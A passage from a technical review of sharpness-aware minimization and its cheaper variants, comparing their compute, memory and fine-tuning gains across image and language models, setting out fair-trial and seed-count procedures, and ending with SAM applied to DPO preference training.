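where $g_l$ is the layer's gradient, $G$ the largest gradient length among the selected layers, $p_{\min}$ the lowest probability allowed and $\alpha$ a step size. Layers that were not selected keep $u_l=p_l$. The new probabilities are the permitted values closest to the $u_l$ in KL divergence.

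Suppose $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.0005$, and two selected layers both have probability 0.2, with gradient lengths of 1 and 0.5. Their provisional probabilities are 0.166 and 0.158, while an unselected layer stays at 0.2. The layer with the larger gradient keeps more of its probability, but both fall relative to unselected layers.

That second effect keeps layers from going without updates. When Cheng and colleagues always chose the layers with the largest gradients, 137 of the 200 layers got no update in the first pass over the data, and training failed. Choosing layers uniformly at random gave 86.19% accuracy on CIFAR-100, below AdamW's 87.49% and SL-SAM's 87.83%.

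Cheng and colleagues emphasise that on RoBERTa, SL-SAM computes gradients for only 44% as many weights per update as AdamW, even counting both of its gradient computations. That figure is a poor guide to training time, because both forward passes still run through every layer, as does the half of the backward pass that carries the gradient down. With 22% of the weights active, the total is about $2\times(1+1+0.22)=4.4$ units, which is 26% less than SAM and 48% more than AdamW. The measured saving against SAM on MNLI, a large sentence-inference dataset, was also 26%. The paper times AdamW only on DeiT, where SL-SAM took 67% longer.

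The other rows in this table come from the same experiments. "Half the steps" means choosing between SAM and plain AdamW at random, with equal probability, before each update. This method is called randomised sharpness-aware training.

| Method | RoBERTa (125 million weights), GLUE average | Llama-3.2-3B, average of eight benchmarks | Time against SAM, RoBERTa on MNLI | Time against SAM, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
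| AdamW | 86.04 | 59.04 | Not reported | Not reported |
| SAM | 86.92 | 59.29 | – | – |
| SAM on half the steps | 86.62 | 59.29 | −23% | −10% |
| ESAM | 86.83 | 59.30 | −5% | −12% |
| SL-SAM | 86.78 | 59.36 | −26% | −21% |

On RoBERTa, SL-SAM keeps most of SAM's gain, though it scores below AdamW on three of the eight tasks. The paper calls SL-SAM's Llama result the best, but the four SAM methods score within 0.07 points of each other. Nearly all of SL-SAM's lead over AdamW on Llama comes from RTE, where the 2.5-point difference equals about seven test examples.

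It is hard to tell from the experiments why SL-SAM works. As printed, the algorithm perturbs each selected layer by length $\rho$, so with 40 selected layers the whole perturbation is about six times as long as SAM's at the same $\rho$. The experiments also don't include an AdamW run with the same layer selection but without perturbation, which would show how much of the result comes from updating fewer layers at a time.

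SL-SAM's peak memory use was 7% lower than SAM's on CoLA, 20% lower on MNLI and 8% lower on Llama, where SAM needed 51 GB with two examples per batch.

### Fewer ascent steps

The easiest way to skip ascent steps is to toss a coin at each update to decide whether to take one. On average, this requires 1.5 times the computation of ordinary training. On DeiT, it took 1.52 times as long as ordinary training, and it was faster than SL-SAM and about as accurate. It saves no memory compared with SAM, because half the updates are still full SAM updates.

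Another option is to switch SAM on only late in training. Running SAM for the last fifth of the steps adds about 20% to the total computation. Cheng and colleagues mention this approach and suggest combining it with theirs, but they didn't test it.

LookSAM computes a new ascent step only at intervals and reuses the old direction in between. *SAMPa* (Xie, Pethick and Cevher, 2024) compared it with SAM and SGD on a residual network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. LookSAM scored 91.42%, SAM scored 94.26%, and SGD scored 94.20% with twice as many passes over the data.

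In the extreme case, every update perturbs the weights along the previous update's gradient and computes only one new gradient. On DeiT, this took 1% longer than AdamW. RoBERTa averaged 86.13 on GLUE, only a tenth of the way from AdamW's average to SAM's. Xie and colleagues found that the same idea did worse than plain SGD in their image tests.

Perturbing the weights with the previous step's gradient fails on the loss $\tfrac12x^2$. Starting from $x=1$, the perturbed weight is $x+\rho$, its gradient is positive, and the update lowers $x$. The next perturbation uses the sign of that old gradient, so it still points in the positive direction after $x$ has passed zero. The perturbed weight settles at the minimum, which leaves the actual weight at $-\rho$. In a real run, the old gradient also comes from a different batch. Bi-LoRA also avoids a second gradient by keeping an old perturbation,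 but corrects it at every step.

### Both gradients at once

SAM's second gradient has to wait for the first, so two GPUs can't compute one each. SAMPa removes the wait by predicting where the weights will be. It keeps an auxiliary set of weights $y_t$ and computes the perturbation from the gradient $g_t$ there:

$$\tilde w_t=w_t+\rho\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|},\qquad y_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,g_t .$$

One GPU then computes the SAM gradient $\tilde g_t$ at $\tilde w_t$ on the current batch. At the same time, the other computes $g_{t+1}$ at the predicted weights $y_{t+1}$ on the next batch. The update mixes the two:

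$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\big[(1-\lambda)\,\tilde g_t+\lambda\,g_{t+1}\big].$$

Because $g_{t+1}$ comes from the next batch, the next perturbation and its SAM gradient use the same examples. With $\lambda=0$, the method is close to plain SAM. Xie and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 for images and 0.1 for text.

SAMPa does not reduce the total computation. Communication between the GPUs took 7.5% of its running time in the reported test, so an update took a little over half as long as SAM's on one GPU. But ordinary SAM can also roughly halve its time with two GPUs by splitting each batch between them, so SAMPa is mainly useful when batches are too small to split efficiently. Each GPU also needs memory for a full model, which rules out simple use with 7 billion 32-bit weights.

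On BERT-base, the reported GLUE average rises from 74.6 with AdamW to 76.6 with SAM and 78.0 with SAMPa. Most of this gain comes from WNLI, a tiny binary task on which the scores were 26.4%, 41.2% and 51.6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so even SAMPa's model hadn't learned the task. Without WNLI, the averages are 80.6, 81.1 and 81.3. The improvement was clearer for a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, which reached 91.79% with SAM and 93.06% with SAMPa.

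### Zeroth-order SAM

Zeroth-order methods train with forward passes alone. They nudge the weights in random directions and estimate the gradient from the changes in the loss. This needs much less memory than backpropagation, because a forward pass can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. *Zero-Order Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZOSA, which combines this approach with SAM.

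ZOSA draws $m$ random vectors $u_i$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, and measures the loss a small distance $\mu$ along each:

$$\hat g=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{L(w+\mu u_i)-L(w)}{\mu}\,u_i .$$

The method moves the weights by $\rho\hat g/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured losses. It then estimates the gradient again at the new point with fresh random vectors and applies that estimate to the original weights. Each update takes $2(m+1)$ forward passes, which is 10 for $m=4$ and 18 for $m=8$, the two values tried. SAM takes the equivalent of 6.

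The estimate is very noisy. With $d$ trainable parameters, the cosine between $\hat g$ and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{m/(m+d-1)}$, or 0.09 for $m=8$ and $d=1000$. With 7 billion parameters it would be about 0.00003, so the ascent step would be close to a random perturbation. The noise also lengthens the estimate, so at $d=1000$ the perturbation is roughly eleven times as long as the effective radius Fu and colleagues give, $\rho/\mu$.

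The ZOSA language experiments reduce this problem by freezing RoBERTa-large and tuning only a vector of 200 to 1,000 entries, which a fixed random matrix turns into a prompt. ZOSA averaged 73.6 on six tasks, compared with 71.2 for the same code without the ascent step. FZOO, the method ZOSA builds on, scored 72.4, so part of the 2.4-point gain may come from tuning.

Fu and colleagues compared ZOSA only with other gradient-free methods, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy it loses by avoiding backpropagation. Its absolute scores are low, with about 55% on RTE, where guessing gives 50%. Cheng and colleagues reached 78% by fully fine-tuning the smaller RoBERTa with AdamW, though they trained far more weights.

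Fu and colleagues state that ZOSA needs little more memory than running the model, but they give no measurements. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would need about 14 GB, plus activations for one layer at a time, provided the code regenerates the random vectors from stored seeds. Training an adapter with ordinary SAM is a better-tested way to work within limited memory. Zeroth-order SAM makes more sense when the user can query a model's loss but not its gradients.

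### Choosing a method

Computing the perturbation from a quarter of the batch is the best first choice for full fine-tuning. It takes a few lines of code, and the measured time matches the computation count. If each device holds only one or two examples, the simplest alternative is to apply SAM at randomly chosen steps. SL-SAM is worth trying when a run slightly exceeds the available memory.

In the table, counted work and measured time are both relative to ordinary training unless a cell says otherwise.

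| Method | Forward / backward passes | Counted work | Measured time | Memory | Largest model fine-tuned | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAM | 2 / 2 | 2.0 | 1.95 (DeiT) | One extra copy of the weights | Llama-3.2-3B | +0.9 (RoBERTa), +0.3 (Llama) against AdamW |
| Quarter-batch ascent | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.25 | About 1.25 (T5) | As SAM | T5 XL, 3 billion weights | "Little loss" against SAM, no figure |
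| K-SAM | 1.6 / 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.92–1.14 (image models from scratch) | About 20% below SGD (same models) | BERT-base | 0.0 against SAM |
| ESAM | 2 / 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.71 (DeiT) | 4–9% below SAM | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.1 (RoBERTa), 0.0 (Llama) against SAM |
| Fisher mask | 2 / 2, plus mask updates | Over 2.0 | No speed-up | SAM plus the mask | BART-large, 0.4 billion weights | +0.7 to +2.0 against SAM |
| SL-SAM | 2 / 2, with fewer weight gradients | 1.5–1.65 | 1.67 (DeiT) | 7–20% below SAM | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.1 (RoBERTa), +0.1 (Llama) against SAM |
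| SAM on half the steps | 1.5 / 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.52 (DeiT) | As SAM | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.3 (RoBERTa), 0.0 (Llama) against SAM |
| Previous gradient reused | 1 / 1 | 1.0 | 1.01 (DeiT) | About 1% below SAM (DeiT) | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.8 (RoBERTa) against SAM |
| SAMPa | 2 / 2, over two GPUs | 2.0 | Just over half of SAM's (image model from scratch) | A full model on each GPU | BERT-base | +0.2 against SAM, without WNLI |
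| ZOSA | 10–18 / 0 | 3.3–6.0 | Not reported | No stored activations; not measured | RoBERTa-large, prompt only | No comparison with SAM |

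## What supervised fine-tuning gains, and how to test it fairly

Most ways of running SAM increase a training run's computation by 25% to 100%. SAM is worth using only if it raises held-out scores more than longer training or a wider hyperparameter search would with the same extra computation. It is best tested in supervised fine-tuning, where every training example comes with its correct output. Gains there are typically below one percentage point, and few of the comparisons gave the baseline equal computation.

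### Image classifiers

Foret and colleagues fine-tuned two EfficientNets, convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. The larger one, EfficientNet-L2, was also trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs. The error rates below are in percent, averaged over five runs for every dataset except ImageNet.

| Dataset | EfficientNet-b7 | b7 with SAM | EfficientNet-L2 | L2 with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
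| Aircraft | 8.15 | 6.80 | 5.80 | 4.82 |
| Flowers | 1.16 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Pets | 4.24 | 3.97 | 3.08 | 2.90 |
| Stanford Cars | 5.94 | 5.18 | 4.93 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.68 | 7.44 | 4.07 | 3.92 |
| Birdsnap | 14.30 | 13.64 | 10.31 | 9.93 |
| Food101 | 7.17 | 7.02 | 3.97 | 3.82 |
| ImageNet | 15.3 | 15.14 | 11.8 | 11.39 |

On the first eight datasets, the 95% intervals with and without SAM never overlap, so luck with seeds doesn't explain the gains. The gains vary a lot in size. With SAM, L2 classified about 70 more of the roughly 8,000 Stanford Cars test images correctly, and four more of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10.

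The ImageNet row is much weaker evidence. Its baselines have no interval, and they equal the published error rates of the downloaded checkpoints, so it seems SAM's models were trained for ten more passes over ImageNet and the baselines for none. When Kim and colleagues trained a vision transformer for three more passes over ImageNet with each method, SAM beat SGD by only 0.02 points.

Some of the gain on the other datasets came from tuning the radius. With a fixed radius of 0.05, b7's average gain over the eight datasets falls from 0.50 to 0.36 points. The paper doesn't describe comparable tuning for the baseline.

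The other imbalance is in computation, because a pass with SAM takes about twice as much as an ordinary pass. When training from scratch on CIFAR, Foret and colleagues let the baseline run for twice as many passes and reported its better score. They mention no such allowance for fine-tuning. Extra passes can change which method wins, as their from-scratch results on ImageNet show. After 100 passes, a 50-layer residual network had an error of 22.5% with SAM and 22.9% without, but ordinary training reached 22.3% after 200 passes. On the two deeper networks, SAM still had the lower error at equal computation, by 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points.

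### Vision transformers and CLIP

Gains on vision transformers have mostly been smaller. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues gained 0.34 points over AdamW on CIFAR-100 with their layer-sparse version of SAM. Three groups have published results for standard SAM with ViT-B/16 on the same dataset. The gain was 0.73 points for Behdin and colleagues, 0.19 for Kaddour, Silva and colleagues in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022), and 0.02 in the scores that Sherborne and colleagues report. The largest and smallest of these three gains both started from a baseline of 88.0%, so a weaker baseline doesn't explain the difference.

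For CLIP, the most relevant recent work tunes the prompt and uses no labels. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". Jang, Jeon and colleagues studied a method that adapts the prompt separately for each test image (*Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The method makes several altered copies of the image, then changes the prompt in a single step to make the average prediction across the copies more certain. This improves accuracy a little but makes the model overconfident.

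They measured overconfidence with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A group of predictions made with 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, has a gap of 10 points. These are averages over ten datasets:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 63.41 | 4.67 |
| Prompt tuning | 64.62 | 11.67 |
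| Prompt tuning with ASAM | 64.18 | 9.78 |
| Prompt tuning with SAM | 61.59 | 4.15 |
| Prompt tuning from a flatter starting prompt | 65.37 | 4.13 |

SAM removed the overconfidence but lowered accuracy. The tuned model was 1.8 points less accurate than untuned CLIP and hardly better calibrated. Jang and colleagues explain that the ascent step moves only towards a less certain prediction, so it can distort the text features and leave the model more certain of a wrong answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the labels would still pull the model towards the right answer, so this failure may not carry over.

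The last row shows their own method. Before any test image arrives, it trains a starting prompt whose text features hardly change under small random perturbations and stay close to the original ones. Calibration improves on nine of the ten datasets, but the gain in accuracy comes entirely from one set of satellite images. On the other nine datasets, accuracy averages 67.0%, against 67.1% for ordinary prompt tuning.

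It is still unclear whether SAM improves calibration when labels are available. Jang and colleagues cite one supervised study in which SAM improved calibration, and another in which data augmentation improved calibration but often led to sharper minima.

### T5 and question answering

Bahri and colleagues reported the best-known results for language models, fine-tuning T5 models of four sizes with the quarter-batch version of SAM. The last three columns give the percentage of answers that match exactly in closed-book question answering, where the model has to answer from memory.

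| Model | SuperGLUE | GLUE | Natural Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 67.7 → 68.4 | 79.8 → 79.9 | 12.4 → 13.1 | 16.5 → 16.9 | 7.3 → 7.8 |
| Base | 75.3 → 78.5 | 84.7 → 85.1 | 18.1 → 20.6 | 22.5 → 24.5 | 15.3 → 17.4 |
| Large | 84.3 → 84.6 | 86.2 → 88.3 | 22.3 → 25.0 | 27.6 → 29.6 | 20.9 → 24.2 |
| XL | 87.2 → 89.1 | 89.9 → 90.2 | 27.5 → 28.8 | 31.6 → 33.3 | 31.1 → 32.6 |

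Each model in the table was trained on a mixture of tasks, so SAM might help only by improving transfer between tasks. Bahri and colleagues tested this by training on each question-answering dataset alone, and SAM again improved the results every time. With the multilingual mT5, the gains in exact match were smaller, between 0.3 and 0.9 points.

All 20 comparisons in the table favour SAM, which would be very unlikely if it made no difference. The size of any one gain is much less certain, because each cell comes from a single run. For example, Large gained 2.1 points on GLUE, but its baseline run probably went badly, because without SAM it scored below the smaller Base model on two of the eight tasks. Nearly half of the gain came from CoLA, where the score rose from 57.8 to 65.6.

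Small test sets have a similar effect on SuperGLUE. Almost two thirds of XL's gain came from two tasks with 56 and 104 examples.

Bahri and colleagues reported SuperGLUE and GLUE scores on the same development sets they used to pick checkpoints. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 250,000 steps and reported the best one separately for each task and metric. Every score is therefore the highest of about 250, and no single checkpoint may reach all the scores in its row. This raises the scores for both methods, but not necessarily equally, since the method whose scores fluctuate more gains more from taking the maximum. They also searched for the radius on SuperGLUE, which favours SAM there. The question-answering experiments avoid that problem because they reused the same radii, but Bahri and colleagues mention no separate validation set for choosing those checkpoints either.

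The gain for Base on SuperGLUE is better supported than a single run would suggest. The paper's sensitivity tests include the default SAM setting three times, with averages of 78.5, 78.5 and 78.6. Scores on single tasks varied far more, with one task ranging from 73 to 78. Across all 15 SAM runs in those tests, which used different radii and group sizes, the average never fell below 76.6. The main weakness in the evidence is that nobody repeated the baseline run, which scored 75.3.

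Unequal computation is less of a concern here than for the EfficientNets, because SAM's runs took only about 25% longer and the baseline's best checkpoint could come from any point in a long run.

### Independent comparisons and weight averaging

Kaddour and colleagues compared SAM with a much cheaper method, stochastic weight averaging. Other researchers had proposed both, which makes the comparison especially useful. Weight averaging trains normally, saves the weights at intervals late in the run, and uses their mean:

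$$\bar w=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k .$$

The mean of several checkpoints' weights tends to lie nearer the middle of a low-loss region than any single checkpoint does. Averaging needs one more copy of the weights and almost no extra computation. *Train Flat, Then Compress* (2022) averaged the last half of the checkpoints for language models and found that averaging and SAM both led to flatter minima than Adam.

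Kaddour and colleagues used at least three seeds per method and used validation data to choose the radius and when to start averaging. These are the changes from the baseline on their language tasks. The first two use FiD, a T5-based model that answers questions using retrieved passages, and the rest use RoBERTa-base. The last column is Kaddour and colleagues' own version of SAM, which averages the weights from a SAM run.

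| Task | Baseline | Averaging | SAM | SAM with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 49.35 | −0.20 | +0.33 | +0.48 |
| TriviaQA | 67.74 | +0.40 | +0.89 | +0.92 |
| CoLA | 60.41 | +0.09 | +1.57 | +1.41 |
| SST-2 | 94.95 | −0.30 | −0.23 | +0.19 |
| MRPC | 89.14 | +0.08 | +0.73 | +0.81 |
| STS-B | 90.40 | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.35 |
| QQP | 91.36 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| MNLI | 87.41 | +0.08 | +0.39 | +0.35 |
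| QNLI | 92.96 | −0.08 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| RTE | 80.09 | −0.23 | +0.70 | −0.46 |

Most of SAM's gains are too uncertain to be convincing individually. Only the gains on TriviaQA, STS-B and MNLI are more than twice the combined standard error of the two methods. The average gain is more convincing, at 0.49 points with a standard error of about 0.17, and is probably the best available estimate of what SAM adds for models of this kind.

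Weight averaging gave no improvement on average, but it is too early to rule it out. Kaddour and colleagues saved one checkpoint per pass through the data, so a short fine-tuning run produces only a few to average, and these probably differ little once the learning rate has decayed. On image models trained from scratch, averaging was competitive with SAM. A wide residual network on CIFAR-100 gained 1.62 points from averaging, 1.82 from SAM and 2.24 from both.

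There were also clear null results. SAM beat the baseline on only five of twelve graph-learning tasks, none of which involved fine-tuning, and one of those five gains was smaller than its standard error. Kaddour and colleagues describe the risk as lopsided, with a worst loss of 0.30 points and a best gain of 2.60, but their tables contain slightly larger losses, such as 0.46 points on RTE for SAM with averaging. They took the learning rate and other shared settings mostly from earlier work, which they say may have held SAM back.

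Zhong and colleagues found more mixed results. Over five seeds, SAM changed the average scores of four large language models by between −0.07 and +0.74 points. It also lowered the CoLA scores of two smaller models, including RoBERTa-base, which lost 0.7 points from a baseline of 61.3. The same model gained 0.6 points from a baseline of 63.7 for Behdin and colleagues, and 1.6 from 60.4 for Kaddour and colleagues. The baselines differed by up to 3.3 points, so the training recipe affected the score more than SAM did.

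Text generation has had less attention. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a model that turns one text into another, to summarise news and correct grammar. With BART-large, SAM raised the main summarisation score from 44.35 to 44.81 and the grammar score from 50.08 to 50.70. With BART-base, the grammar score rose from 41.06 to 45.78, a suspiciously large gain. For these tasks they tested significance by resampling the test examples, which cannot detect an unlucky baseline run.

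### Instruction-tuned models with billions of weights

There is very little evidence about SAM on the kind of model that most people now fine-tune. The T5 XL result dates from 2021, and that model, though it has 3 billion weights, was not instruction-tuned. Cheng and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned Llama model, also with 3 billion weights, and SAM raised its average over eight benchmarks by only 0.25 points. About six more correct answers on RTE alone would raise the average by the same amount.

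With adapters, SAM gained 0.8 points on models with 8 and 14 billion weights. For full fine-tuning, none of these comparisons uses a model with more than 3 billion weights. None of them tests long reasoning chains or tool use either. It is reasonable to expect a small gain on such models, but nobody has shown one.

### Little data, noisy labels and shifted test data

People often recommend SAM for small datasets, and the EfficientNet results loosely fit this. The largest relative reductions in b7's error were on Flowers, Aircraft and Cars, which each have fewer than 10,000 training images. But Pets is also small, and its error fell by only 6%. Foret and colleagues also used data augmentation on CIFAR but not on the small datasets, which left more overfitting for SAM to reduce.

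Bahri and colleagues tested the idea directly by training on 2% to 80% of the data. These are SAM's gains in points with all the data and with 5% of it. The question-answering columns are averages over the three datasets.

| Model | SuperGLUE, all data | SuperGLUE, 5% | Questions, all data | Questions, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Large | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
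| XL | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

SAM helps with small datasets, but the claim that it helps *more* there has only moderate support. On SuperGLUE, three of the four models gained more from SAM with less data. On question answering, the gains in points shrank or stayed the same with less data. Bahri and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because they use relative gains. For Base on Natural Questions, the relative gain was 13.8% with all the data and 16.6% with 5% of it, but that 16.6% is a rise from 4.8 to 5.6. Even in relative terms, the benefit seemed to peak at around 20% of the data.

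Zhong and colleagues also found gains from SAM at every sampling rate from 10% to 90%. In one of these tests, their Fisher-mask version beat plain SAM by 15 points. A gap that wide suggests some of the plain SAM runs failed.

For noisy labels the effect is much larger, but the evidence comes from a single set-up. Foret and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 from scratch after changing a share of the training labels at random. They compared SAM with ordinary SGD and with mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images. These are accuracies on correctly labelled test images:

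| Share of labels changed | SGD | Mixup | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8 | 93.0 | 95.1 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| 60% | 48.2 | 83.8 | 90.5 |
| 80% | 26.2 | 70.2 | 77.9 |

The result depends heavily on the radius. In a related test that trained the network a second time on its own predictions, with 60% of labels changed, validation error was 52.3% without SAM, 47.1% at the usual radius of 0.05, 8.7% at 0.1 and 23.3% at 0.2. With 80% changed, 0.05 was best and 0.1 was far worse. Foret and colleagues chose the radius using correctly labelled images, which someone with a noisy dataset may not have. Real labelling mistakes also tend to follow patterns, and a pretrained model starts from features that already separate many classes, so it would be a mistake to expect gains this large in fine-tuning. A noisy dataset is still a good reason to try SAM with a few hundred carefully checked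 validation examples.

The idea that SAM helps most when test data differ from training data has the weakest support. In the language-transfer tests reported with TRAM, SAM improved the classifier about equally in English (0.9 points) and in the unseen languages (0.8 points). Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on one task and transferred it to four others, but they quantify only their Fisher mask's gain over SAM, which is little evidence of SAM's gain over Adam.

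### Running a fair trial

Unequal tuning is the easiest way to get a misleading result. Suppose SAM has no effect and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If someone runs the baseline once, runs SAM once at each of three radii, and reports the best SAM score, SAM will appear to win by 0.42 points on average, which is as large as many published gains.

The learning rate matters too. Chen and Zhou tuned the learning rate, weight decay and radius for SAM, then used the same settings for SGD wherever possible. This suits their purpose of comparing versions of SAM, but it makes the gap between SAM and SGD hard to interpret. Tuning for the baseline and then adding SAM has the opposite bias, which favours the baseline.

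This procedure avoids both problems:

1. Set aside a validation set and a test set. Write down the metric and the smallest gain that would justify the cost.
2. Compare four methods: the base optimiser for the usual number of steps, the base optimiser for twice as many, weight averaging, and SAM for the usual number. The longer run needs its own learning-rate schedule, stretched to the full length. For quarter-batch SAM, 1.25 times the steps is the fair match.
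3. Give SAM and the base optimiser the same computation for tuning. Three radii with three learning rates make nine SAM runs, which take as much computation as 18 ordinary ones. The same budget lets the base optimiser try six learning rates at both lengths.
4. Choose all settings on the validation set, and apply one rule for picking the checkpoint to every method. If the model has to do several tasks, pick one checkpoint for all of them.
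5. Train the chosen settings again with new seeds. Keep failed runs in the results, or report them separately for every method.
6. Use the test set once. Report the average difference with a confidence interval.

Weight averaging needs no extra training runs, because the ordinary runs already produce the checkpoints. In a short run, it makes sense to save them every few hundred steps over the second half. Averaging the weights from the SAM runs takes just as little extra compute.

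### How many seeds

Suppose that a gain of 0.5 points would be worthwhile and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $n$ seeds per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The usual standard is to detect a real gain $\delta$ four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. That requires the gain to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

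$$n\approx\frac{2\times2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\sigma=\delta$, which gives 16 seeds per method. The standard deviation is itself an estimate, and allowing for that raises the number to 17.

Most of the studies above used one to five seeds. With three seeds per method, a real half-point gain would be significant only about one time in six, and with five, less than one time in three. With three seeds, a difference also has to reach about 1.1 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate that half-point gain by a factor of two or more.

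The number of seeds needed rises with the square of the noise. If the standard deviation is 1 point, detecting the same gain takes about 64 seeds per method, while on a large, stable dataset with a standard deviation of 0.1, three are plenty. A pilot of five baseline runs roughly shows which case applies. Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the number needed, because each pair of runs then shares its data order and the starting weights of any new layer. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, about ten pairs are enough. SAM may quickly make the paired runs diverge, though, so the correlation has to be measured from actual runs.

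More seeds do not make up for a small test set. If one model is right and the other wrong on 5% of examples, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 points on RTE's 277 examples. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 16,000 examples.

If an ordinary run takes one hour, running 17 seeds of SAM and 17 of the base optimiser at each of the two lengths takes 85 hours, before any tuning. Few people will spend that long on one small task. Running a few seeds on each of several tasks is a better use of the time, because the average over tasks can be clear even when no single result is, as it was for Kaddour and colleagues.

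## Preference training and reinforcement learning

After supervised fine-tuning, many language models learn from comparisons between answers or from checks on their own answers. This further training makes some answers less likely as well as making others more likely, which changes what SAM does.

### Training without a single correct output

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$: a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Its loss is

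$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, $\beta$ is a scale factor, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The supervised loss rises whenever the correct answer becomes less likely. The DPO loss depends only on how the preferred answer does relative to the rejected one. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and divides that of the rejected one by ten, the DPO loss still falls.

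Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers instead of target text. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing its final number with the known result. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With two correct answers out of six, the correct ones get 1.41 and the wrong ones −0.71. The gradient is the average of $A_i\nabla\log p(o_i|x)$, where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $o_i$. Moving the weights in RLVR also changes which answers the model would write, whereas a supervised dataset stays the same.

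### The squeezing effect in DPO

Making a rejected answer less likely mostly raises the probability of whichever answer is already the most likely, which researchers call the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to an answer outside the preference pair, 0.2 to the preferred answer and 0.1 to the rejected one. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits, aimed only at lowering the rejected answer, changes these to 0.832, 0.144 and 0.024, so the preferred answer becomes less likely too. DPO also raises the preferred answer directly, but not always by enough to make up for this loss.

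Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute the effect to curvature. They study a classifier with logits $z=W\phi$, in which the features $\phi$ stay fixed and only the output matrix $W$ learns. Let $r=p-y$ be the residual, where $y$ is 1 for the labelled answer and 0 elsewhere, and let $H_z$ be the Hessian with respect to the logits. For a small learning rate $\eta$, one SAM step gives

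$$r_{t+1}\approx\left(I-\eta\mu H_z-\eta\mu\tilde\rho H_z^2\right)r_t,\qquad \mu=\|\phi\|^2,\quad \tilde\rho=\frac{\rho\sqrt\mu}{\|r_t\|}.$$

Along an eigenvector of $H_z$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the step multiplies the residual by $1-\eta\mu(\lambda+\tilde\rho\lambda^2)$. For a preferred answer, the step shrinks the residual, and SAM shrinks it faster. Luo and colleagues treat training on a rejected answer as a step with negative $\eta$, so the residual grows, fastest where the curvature is highest. A negative SAM radius counteracts this growth.

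The DPO loss already contains the rejected answer with its sign reversed, so real code doesn't need a negative radius. An ordinary ascent step makes the rejected answer slightly more likely, and the gradient that lowers its probability is weaker after that step. In the example, an ascent step of length 0.5 in the logits would leave the preferred answer at 0.157 instead of 0.144.

Besides assuming fixed features, this analysis leaves out a factor in the DPO gradient that grows as the gap between the two answers narrows. The ascent step narrows the gap, so this factor strengthens the push on the rejected answer again. The proof that SAM helps the labelled answer also assumes that nearly all the probability lies on two answers. Still, when Luo and colleagues tracked GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B during training, SAM raised the probability of preferred answers and stopped the most likely answers from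 becoming more likely.

### Logits-SAM

Their method, Logits-SAM, perturbs only the output matrix:

1. Run the model forward once and keep the final hidden states.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the output matrix alone, and rescale it to length $\rho$.
3. Recompute the logits from the same hidden states with the perturbed matrix.
4. Backpropagate the new loss through the whole model, and update the original weights.

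Only the output layer needs extra computation, and it holds 4.6% of the weights in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. Training Pythia took 2–3% longer. Plain SAM ran out of memory on the same two GPUs.

The scores below compare each training method with and without Logits-SAM. SLiC-HF and CPO are variants of preference training. The first two columns show how often a judge preferred Pythia-2.8B's answer to the answer people had preferred. The other columns show scores for Mistral-7B.

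| Method | Dialogue (HH) | Summaries (TL;DR) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.4 → 60.5 | 34.8 → 36.6 | 13.1 → 13.9 | 19.0 → 23.1 | 5.49 → 5.79 |
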